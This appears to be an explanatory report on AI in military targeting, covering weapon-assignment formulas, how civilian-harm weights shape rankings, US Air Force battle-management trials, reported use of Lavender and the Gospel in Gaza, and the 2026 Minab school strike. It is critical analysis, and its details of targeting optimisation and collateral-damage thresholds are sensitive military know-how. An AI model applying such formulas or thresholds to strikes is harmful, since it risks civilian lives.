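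The best plan depends as much on the values assigned to the targets as on the probabilities. If somebody raises the radar's value from 10 to 30, the best plan sends both weapons to the radar and leaves the truck alone. The plan changes at a value of 28. Such a value is a judgment about what serves the commander's aim, and an analyst may have entered it weeks earlier for a different phase of the campaign.

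The formula also does not account for restraint. This version requires every weapon to be assigned to a target. Other versions could let a weapon stay unused, but the objective would still not reward this, because sending one more weapon can never raise the surviving value. The formula has no term for civilians either. This omission is easier to defend in air defence, the setting Pytlak and colleagues have in mind, where the targets are incoming missiles and aircraft. It is serious if a force applies the same formula to buildings in a town.

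Until recently, long computing times limited the use of this calculation for large numbers of weapons and targets. The problem belongs to a class (NP-complete) for which no known method is fast on every large case. Pytlak and colleagues say that solving the basic form above for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes several tens of minutes or more. Newer methods handle more than 10,000 of each. They treat every set of weapons that could go to a target as a separate "pattern", start with a small stock of patterns, and add a new one only if it would improve the plan.

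Those figures are for the static problem, in which all the targets are known at the start. In the dynamic problem, new targets appear at random during the fighting. Pytlak and colleagues plan several stages ahead and replan as the situation changes. This works well in their numerical tests, but the reason for a pairing may no longer apply after the plan changes. An approver who was told at ten o'clock why the drone was assigned to the truck may be looking at a different plan, with different reasons, a few minutes later.

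### The weight on civilian harm

Suppose the developers do add a term for civilians and rank each option by a simple score:

score = 100p − λc

Here p is the chance of success, c is the expected number of civilian casualties, and λ (lambda) is the weight given to each casualty. Option A is a large bomb and option B is a small one.

| Option | p | c | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
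| A | 0.9 | 2 | 80 | 50 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 69 | 66 |

At a weight of 5 the software recommends A, and at 20 it recommends B. The scores are equal when 90 − 2λ = 70 − 0.2λ, or when λ is about 11. At that weight, one expected casualty cancels out 11 percentage points of the chance of success. Most people would want to think about a trade like that before accepting it, but a commander who sees "A: 80, B: 69" has accepted one without knowing it.

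An engineer might have chosen the 5 during testing because the rankings looked sensible. Or the developers might have adjusted it until the software's rankings matched earlier staffs' choices, which would carry over those staffs' habits. A language model may have no λ to look up, although its rankings would still imply some trade-off between success and harm. Public descriptions of Maven don't give its scoring rule, so this example shows how a ranking can hide a judgement, not how any fielded system works.

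The estimate of c can also change which option ranks higher. At a weight of 5, A ranks above B only if its expected casualties are below 4.2. If the analysts estimated 2 casualties when they should have estimated 5, perhaps because a second family had moved into the building, B was the better option by the software's own rule.

The law's proportionality test forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Weighting civilian harm by λ does not apply that test, because the score includes the strike's chance of success but not the value of success. Option A gets 80 points whether the target is an army headquarters or one truck. A ranking also always puts some option first, even when every option would be unlawful. Multiplying p by the target's value would help account for military advantage, but the score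 would still apply the same penalty per civilian to every attack, and the law sets no fixed penalty. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, writes for West Point's Modern War Institute that AI should support proportionality assessments, not replace them.

Lowrance and his co-authors would at least give the commander a dial for risk tolerance. A controller combines the dial's setting with the AI model's confidence in each detection to determine how many steps a person must check. People verify the output of every step when both are low, while the software runs everything up to the final authorisation when both are high. A human always gives that authorisation. They considered letting commanders set the model's confidence threshold directly, but thought commanders would not find it intuitive to express risk that way. Commanders would probably find λ unintuitive too. The dial is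 an improvement because commanders can see it, but it controls the amount of checking, so a commander could turn it to its most cautious setting and still receive options ranked at a weight of 5. Showing p and c separately, along with the weight at which the order changes, would be more useful.

### Options that never reach the list

The same example could include an option C, which is to wait until night, when the building is almost empty. The chance of success falls slightly, to 0.85, because the target may leave, but the expected casualties fall to 0.1. C scores 84.5 at a weight of 5 and 83 at a weight of 20, so it beats A and B at both weights. If the software searches only for strikes that are possible within the hour, it never shows C, whatever the value of λ. The commander then carefully compares A and B without seeing the best option.

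The wording of a task can exclude options in the same way. In one of the US Air Force experiments described below, developers built tools to find "the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target", according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The available means included space and cyber capabilities as well as bombs. But the task already specified that the target should be destroyed, so nothing in it would lead a tool to suggest jamming the target for an hour, warning people away from it, or leaving it alone.

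Crifasi points out that even "destroy" has a time component, because a destroyed target must be unable to perform its main function for the rest of the mission. He doubts that a general-purpose language model would grasp this without training on doctrine and on models of what munitions do. His example is Meta's LLaMA, and the best current models could probably recite the definition. Establishing what p measures is a harder problem. A "90 percent chance of success" might mean that the bomb hits, that the building collapses, or that the enemy can't use the site until the river crossing is over. "Disable" is even less clear, since it covers both a pump that is out of action for two hours and one that is out for two weeks. If the screen doesn't show which meaning applies, the commander will naturally assume the one that matters to the plan.

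When munitions data is out of date, software can offer weapons the squadron no longer has and leave out ones it does have. It may propose a small bomb that the squadron used up yesterday, and the staff then has to find a substitute quickly. Or it may offer only large bombs because it is using last night's inventory and the squadron received small ones this morning. Nobody notices the second mistake, because the software doesn't show the missing option. In September 2026 Croxton reported Stanley's view that the Iran war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory.

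Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data software needs to choose a weapon exists only in slides and spreadsheets at individual units. Planners rarely know exactly what will be available on the day, so squadrons usually promise a set number of flights with a standard load of weapons. The only reason for using a particular bomb may then be that it was already on the aircraft. They also warn that staffs sometimes work from old copies of the target list and the no-strike list, and may strike something that another office has since protected. A shared database would prevent many of these mistakes, which is a good argument for the software, but squadrons would need to keep it up to date.

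Second-order consequences are the hardest to include because they depend on what people decide. Physics and test data can give a bomb's chance of hitting a pump house, but not the chance that the enemy brigade will then stop, steal diesel from farms or attack two days early. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, except those based on physics. It advises commanders to be more sceptical of such predictions than of a missile's calculated point of impact. It adds that some of the uncertainty can't be removed, just as a thousand coin flips won't tell anyone how the next one will land. Yet software can display both kinds of probability in the same format, so a commander can't tell from the number alone whether it is based on physics or on a prediction of human decisions.

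### Machine-made courses of action

A course of action is a fuller plan than a match between a weapon and a target, because it sets out who does what, in what order and with what support. For instance, a bomber could approach from any of several directions, and each route would need different tankers, jamming and reconnaissance.

Language models have made such plans much quicker to write. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that Maven can draft courses of action. COA-GPT, a research system by Goecks and colleagues, takes a mission description as text or an image and returns plans within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several similar programmes, including Thunderforge, by Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, which the American commands for the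 Indo-Pacific and Europe have piloted for large-scale planning.

The best public evidence on how well software does this comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, company teams and one team of the Air Force's own programmers write tools for a single type of decision. Battle managers, the serving officers and airmen who direct aircraft during a fight, then use the tools in a simulated battle.

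In the first DASH sprint, battle managers played one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar, but not identical, scenario with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force, and most of the published results come from her articles or from interviews with the officers in charge. The table gives the main results.

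| Experiment | Decision | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Decisions seven times faster with software | Three times as many valid solutions; machine errors on par with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use on a target | Under 10 seconds, against about 16 minutes | Machine errors similar to human ones |
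| DASH 3, September 2025 | Full courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | Best software 97% viable; humans 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three decisions in a row | Five or six taskings in the time of one | Analysis still under way at the time of the report |

The software in DASH 2 was much faster than the human operators, but officers gave different figures for how much. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the machines were sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds where the operators took 16 minutes, which is 120 times faster, and that it produced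 ten options to their three. The two officers may have been comparing different things.

General Claude was less impressed by the machine-made plans, which he said "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he described software that would pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. He thought two weeks was too short to build in checks, and expected that a human would have to review such plans for the foreseeable future.

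Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Ohlund said that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid and that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent validity, 90 of 300 options would be invalid, and after the fix up to 30 still could be. No battle manager will read 300 options. The tools ranked them, so the validity of the few at the top matters most, but the published results don't include it.

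The large number of options had one clear benefit. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors on something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, but a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Human planners overlook options out of habit too, and software can suggest them. However, Mucheberger also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Someone without that training may welcome a suggestion but be unable to judge whether it is good.

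In *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), Ohlund credits the best software in DASH 3 with 97 percent viable plans, compared with 48 percent for people working in the usual way. If more than half of the human plans would have failed, the software doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. But this compares the best of seven teams' tools with ordinary human performance, and Henley gives no figures for the other six. The simulation also could not fully include weather, which had spoiled plans in DASH 2, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

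These percentages all measure whether a plan would work. The published results don't show whether the battle managers could explain why the software ranked the first plan above the second, or identify what it had left out. The tools in DASH 2 often gave reasons for their rankings, which made operators more confident, but DefenseScoop doesn't mention anyone checking whether the reasons were right.

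In May 2026 the Air Force connected several tools in an experiment called MASH. One company's tool identified and categorised objects, another's matched them with available capabilities, and a third's wrote courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking without the software and could finish five or six in that time with it. If each tool were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73 percent of the time. A commander who sees the finished plan can't easily tell which tool went wrong. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that he wants computers to "ruminate over every possible multi-domain effect" so that staff can hand the right commander a "menu of decisions" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

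Another sprint, in the summer of 2026, came closer to the decisions commanders face. The organisers changed the rules of engagement while the simulation was running and set problems that had, in Ohlund's words, "no perfect answer". Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no error rates for this sprint. An error rate is hard to define for such problems because the best option depends on how much weight each drawback is given.

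## What did reviewers in Gaza reportedly know about the targets they approved?

The most detailed public accounts of officers approving machine-recommended targets in wartime are about the war in Gaza. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel began a bombing campaign in which software proposed many of the targets. Almost everything known about how people reviewed those proposals comes from intelligence personnel who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two sister publications in Israel.

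+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, published in November 2023, draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence and describes a system called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. For *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war, and revealed two more systems, Where's Daddy? and Lavender. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, reprints much of his report.

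### The three systems

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Reported human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Large amounts of intelligence data | Buildings to bomb, including homes of suspected militants | A short look at each target |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents | A rating from 1 to 100 of how likely each person is to be a militant | A check that the person is male |
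| Where's Daddy? | Names of listed people, with tracking data | An alert when one of them is at home | An officer marks the house for bombing |

The Israeli military has confirmed that the Gospel exists, and its spokesperson said on 2 November 2023 that the system uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that an AI-assisted "machine" produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with the 50 a year the army had once produced there. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (OPB, 2023) reports that the military credits the Gospel with reducing civilian casualties, while critics call it unproven. A member of the army's new targeting division told +972 that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to "delve deep into the target", and felt judged by how many targets they produced.

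Lavender's developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, so that it could look for the same characteristics in everyone else. Abraham takes examples from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. These characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't name Lavender. If Lavender uses signs like these, they probably became less reliable once the bombing began, because people fleeing a war also change phones and addresses.

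A source who worked with Lavender's data science team objected that the training data included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He thought this made the software more likely to flag civilians who communicate in similar ways. An officer looking at a name on the list would have seen no sign that the training data included these employees.

The tracking system Where's Daddy? could follow thousands of people at once. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to it "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

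### Where the figures come from

Four of Abraham's six sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer he calls B. said this was the peak, and that the total kept changing with the rating needed to count as a Hamas operative. McKernan and Davies (2024), in *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, reported the same number in the Guardian. But +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) notes, so the Guardian report does not independently confirm Abraham's.

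The 20-second figure comes only from B., who was describing his own work. He did "dozens" of these checks a day. Even 90 would have taken only half an hour, so the check was apparently short because the procedure required so little, and not only because officers were busy. B. said that officers checked more at first but stopped doing so once the system seemed to be right most of the time.

The error rate of about 10 percent comes from an internal test that several sources described. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it had correctly identified 90 percent as affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists. Because the staff sampled people already on the list, the figure accounts for the base rate.

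With a sample of 300, the sampling error would be only about three percentage points either way. The definition of "affiliated" is a bigger problem, since a police officer on the Hamas government's payroll might count as affiliated without being a fighter. B. also said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that under broader definitions the system began to flag police and civil defence workers. A test of the earlier list can't establish the error rate of a longer one. The true number of wrong names could be well above 3,700, which is 10 percent of 37,000.

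According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Abraham also reports that the target was sometimes not in the house when the bomb fell, because officers had not checked in real time whether he was there. Even if 90 percent of the names on a list were correct, many strikes could therefore still kill no militant.

### What a reviewer could know in 20 seconds

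In earlier wars, before adding someone to the target list, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior militant, find his home and contact details, and establish when he was at home. For the suspected junior militants on Lavender's list, the sources say the only identity check required was that the target was a man, which B. could tell from a voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check could not detect a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly listed, or a man answering his militant brother's phone.

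The reviewer could therefore say what the target was, which answers only part of the first of the four questions an approver should be able to answer. The grounds for identifying the man as a militant, and the age of the evidence, remained in the system. Officers had no duty to look at the raw intelligence or to ask why Lavender had picked him. At most, they could say that the list had done well in a test.

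Reviewers also didn't have to work out why killing a particular target would serve the army's aim, because the army had already made all members of Hamas's military wing targets, regardless of rank. One source found it surprising to bomb a house for a soldier of such low importance and called these men "garbage targets".

Commanders had also largely decided how to strike the targets. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save more expensive weapons. It struck them at home, usually at night with their families present, because they were easiest to find there. One source said that officers were allowed to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again.

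Officers still considered civilian harm, but only by comparing an estimate with a fixed limit. One of +972's sources said that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. That comparison takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of what the militant does. The estimates could also be wrong, because Abraham reports that automated software miscounted the people in each household.

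Senior commanders received more attention. An officer who defended the use of Lavender said that verification was worth an intelligence officer's time only for them. American doctrine also reserves vetting for certain targets, but the criterion is a high risk of a mistake. According to B., Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and didn't know who they were, which would mean that the army did the least checking on the targets it knew least about.

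B. also made the best argument for the system, saying he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A fixed threshold can restrain angry people, but by B.'s own account, officers lowered the system's threshold while others shouted at them for more targets.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejects most of this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently, and its commanders must assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm separately for each strike. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

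Public evidence casts doubt on the denial about prediction. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the army had first used the tool in May 2021. He stressed that people make the decisions. Israeli intelligence therefore had software of this kind before the war, although the lecture can't show how officers used it once the war began.

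The dispute about review is harder to settle because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be telling the truth. Outsiders would need to see the standing orders, a sample of target files, and a log of how long each reviewer spent on them, none of which is public. The IDF also states that a clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided, but it could still have used only unguided bombs on junior militants.

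Casualty data indirectly supports one part of the officers' account, the bombing of homes. According to UN figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to just 1,340 families. These figures don't show who was on a list or why. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, a review of the Israeli tools, describes the available information about them as "incomplete".

The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One, whom Abraham calls E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Yet the general approval of Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another source said everyone on them went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. If E. is right, the unchecked lists mattered for a much shorter time than the rest of the report suggests.

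### New testimony in 2026

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered a documentary, *NAZA*, at the Venice Film Festival. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. Not all 24 are new witnesses, because some of this testimony had already appeared in their earlier reports. The film's title is the army's shorthand for collateral damage. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* describes a "NAZA number" for each potential strike, which is the number of civilian deaths the army considers acceptable.

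One officer in the film says that in hundreds of cases he knew in real time that a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and cleared the bombing anyway. Reviewers may therefore have known more about the civilians who would die than about why the targeted man was on the list.

Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, argues that intelligence and damage estimates were only inputs to decisions that others made. That objection is reasonable, since an intelligence officer may not see what a commander weighs later. But the commander would depend on the file, and if nobody had examined the evidence behind a name, the commander could not judge from the file whether that evidence was any good.

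The official response has focused on the film *NAZA*. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, asked the army whether it had begun investigating the film. The army had not, because officials hadn't seen it. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he would seek to revoke the citizenship of anyone who defames Israeli soldiers. Neither step would involve examining how the army chose its targets. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the military declined to answer the Guardian's questions about a large language model that its intelligence branch has been building.

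### What the software caused and what commanders decided

About two days into the war, Netanyahu reportedly asked the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. Halevi answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells this exchange from an Israeli newspaper and argues that AI gave the leaders the means to carry out their intent. By 10 November the army had struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in the 2014 war.

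Some of the destruction had little to do with Lavender. About half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. +972's sources say the army bombs these mainly so that civilians will put pressure on Hamas. By the fourteenth day, 1,903 children in Gaza had died. The army gave its general approval to Lavender's lists at about that time, so the approval can't explain those deaths, although officers were already using Lavender as an auxiliary tool.

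In a rough example of strikes on homes, the limit commanders set on civilian deaths matters far more than Lavender's mistakes. One officer imagined a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses and Lavender is right about 90 of the men. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, including the ten men Lavender wrongly listed. Perfect identification would have spared those ten men and the 100 people living with them, or 11 percent of the civilians. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would have ruled out all 100 strikes.

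But commanders needed a quick way to find tens of thousands of junior militants before they could apply the policy to them, and Lavender provided it. They could still choose how carefully to check the results. Working ten hours a day, 200 analysts could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in less than three weeks.

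## What does the strike on the Minab school show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, at least two missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American databases still listed the site as a military facility, about ten years after a fence had separated the school from the neighboring naval base. One American analyst had noticed changes there by 2019. The error was in the records before Maven or any other software processed them and produced a recommendation, whereas the reported problem in Gaza was that officers barely checked the software's output.

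Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. In late September 2026 the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

### The school and the base

The school is called Shajareh Tayyebeh. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, more than 30 Iranian schools share that name and serve families with close ties to the state or to the Revolutionary Guard, which ran the base. Some pupils at the Minab school were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families with no such connection.

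The school building was once part of the base, and satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015. By 2018 a commercial satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings, and one from December 2025 showed dozens of children in the yard. The school also had its own website.

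The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, the staff phoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but witnesses quoted by Airwars put the first missile at about 11:16 or 11:20. Many parents had not yet arrived when it hit. A teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first.

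The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first, and his administration has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

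### How many people died

| Who counted | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the Minab hospital, first evening | At least 108 | Not given |
| Iranian officials, early March | At least 175 | Most of them |
| Iranian state media, the figure most often repeated | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, as CNN quotes them | 182 | 168 |
| The county prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
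| Airwars, updated 8 October | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor said 168 was the earlier total for all the dead, so the version with 168 children and 14 adults probably comes from mistaking that total for the number of children. His own total of 156 includes 26 teachers, seven parents and a six-month-old fetus.

The Airwars figure of 157 is the best supported, because its researchers identified all 157 people by name from many sources. Airwars's upper estimate is 168. Another passage in the same record gives a minimum of 152, including 117 children, but that figure seems to be left over from an earlier stage of the count.

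### What the records contained

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main American database of possible targets. Each numbered entry has one agency responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry.

The database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its information by hand. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the change is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the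 mid-2010s, some American target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

The table follows the information about the site up to the morning of the strike.

| Person or system | What they had | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst, 2019 | A note about changes at the site | It stayed in a tool with no link to MIDB |
| Later reviewers | The existing entry | They left it unchanged |
| MIDB and MARS | Warnings that information on Iranian targets was too old to use | Senior commanders approved the targets anyway |
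| Central Command's targeting staff | DIA data that labelled the school building as military | They used it to set the missile's coordinates |
| Maven | The same site, among many other candidates | It became a recommended target for the first day |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Nothing, because nobody on these teams reviewed the site | The strike went ahead |

Reports differ on what the analyst wrote in 2019. The Decoder describes a note about changes at the site, but an American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. If the official is right, someone in American intelligence knew what the target was, the first thing an approver should ask, seven years before the strike. A note that mentioned only changes would just have been a reason to look at the site again. Either way, target developers could not see the note from the official database,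 and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

It is also unclear what the official entry called the building. One person told the Washington Post that it was listed as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. Later accounts refer to a Revolutionary Guard facility. All of these labels are military or could be taken as military, so an approver would have had no reason to think children might be there.

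The New York Times reports that the DIA's data marked the school building itself as a military target, though other accounts say the base was the intended target and the school beside it was hit by accident. If the Times is right, the missiles probably hit what their operators had aimed at, and a more accurate weapon would not have saved anyone.

### Reviews and warnings that changed nothing

Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst's warning. Kaine (2026) asked why, and what procedure exists for reviewing a target after someone raises a concern.

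Part of the answer may be that reviewers validated the target without vetting it. If the entry reads "Revolutionary Guard naval facility" and the commander wants to destroy Iran's navy, the target passes validation every time. Ten such reviews give no more information about the building than one, because each starts from the same label. Only vetting would test the label, and it requires someone to look at newer evidence.

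Vetting is optional, so outsiders don't know whether anyone vetted this target. Central Command did review its targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official quoted in The Decoder's summary found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. But three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation.

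Vetting only the risky cases might not have helped at Minab, because the official entry did not show the risk. Staff choosing cases from the entries alone would have had no reason to pick this one except the entry's age.

In July, CNN reported, based on three sources, that both the MIDB and MARS databases had warned that information about targets in Iran needed updating before use. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) recounts that report. It says that only a senior officer could approve adding a target to a strike list, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings to save time. Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to Common Dreams, they used the word "expediency".

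Analysts were trying to update thousands of entries under heavy pressure. They started with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to American forces, and left fixed facilities for later. That order makes sense for protecting troops, because a missile launcher, unlike a naval base, may have moved since yesterday. But the use of a fixed building can change, and nobody had asked which old entries would lead to the most civilian deaths if they were wrong.

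A basic check of each target might not have taken long. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare an entry with a recent image and search the web for the site, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. The DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies imagery, have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at commands such as this one. Most of them were busy with other work, and the planners would have needed to know in advance which 1,000 targets came first. Still, the obstacle was probably priorities more than a lack of time.

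Newer pictures might not have been necessary. The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the playground markings were already there. CNN's sources say the records were more than ten years old. Only the inquiry can settle whether somebody failed to examine a picture closely, as the first account implies, or the picture was too old to show the school as it now was.

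Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. CIA director George Tenet gave Congress a similar explanation in 1999 for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, saying that database maintenance "has suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin".

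### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had also dismissed most of its specialists in reducing harm to civilians. Their number across the department fell by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. CNN attributes the cuts at Central Command to decisions Hegseth made before the war.

The department also shrank its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered it to create in 2022. Wes Bryant, who ran the center's assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the reduction ended its work on updating no-strike lists. If the school had been on a no-strike list, a simple comparison with the target list should have revealed the conflict.

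The people lost in these cuts might have caught the error by asking a question that the targeting staff had not asked, but the cuts can't explain how the error arose. The entry was wrong for years before Hegseth took office, including while the center was growing, and Bryant says people in the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date.

### Did Maven recommend the school?

People first suspected AI, particularly Anthropic's Claude, which was then part of Maven. One local news site quoted a Pentagon programmer as saying that the department had integrated "a Claude-based system" into many core decisions. Defense One replied that this misunderstood Claude's role, since Claude was only one component of Maven.

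In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on ordinary human failure. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion, citing former officers and people familiar with the campaign. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can, and even an internet search would have found the school.

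Six months later, Bloomberg published an account based on information from officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. Torpey (2026) reports on that account for the technology site Gizmodo in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The officials blamed bad intelligence and old satellite imagery, as others had, but they also said that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. These people expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

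On this account, the site was an old entry in the databases, which listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed it into Maven with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes, when it had once taken hours.

The earlier reporting mostly fits this account. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post he would be surprised if the facility had not already been on a target list, because the United States had prepared for a war with Iran for decades. Albergotti's sources also thought it was probably already on one. But planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and a person familiar with the planning did not know whether the school was among them. Some of the targets came from Israeli intelligence, but Israel says it had no connection with this strike.

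The recommendation to strike the site on the first day may have mattered more than it seems. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources say that this pace left less time for further checks. If the site had ranked lower, analysts might have had days or weeks to get to its entry. Maven made this pace possible, but the demand for an overwhelming opening attack came from the Trump administration.

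Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. Palantir did not write the entry, but its defence doesn't explain why users believed the system would check the data for them, or whether its screens and training did anything to correct that belief.

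A more important gap is that no public account explains whether the warnings in MIDB and MARS also appeared in Maven. If Maven dropped them when it imported the entries, its users lost the information they needed to answer the second question, how recent the evidence was, and the fault would lie mainly in the design. If Maven displayed them, people ignored them twice, which would be mainly a failure of command and would need a different remedy.

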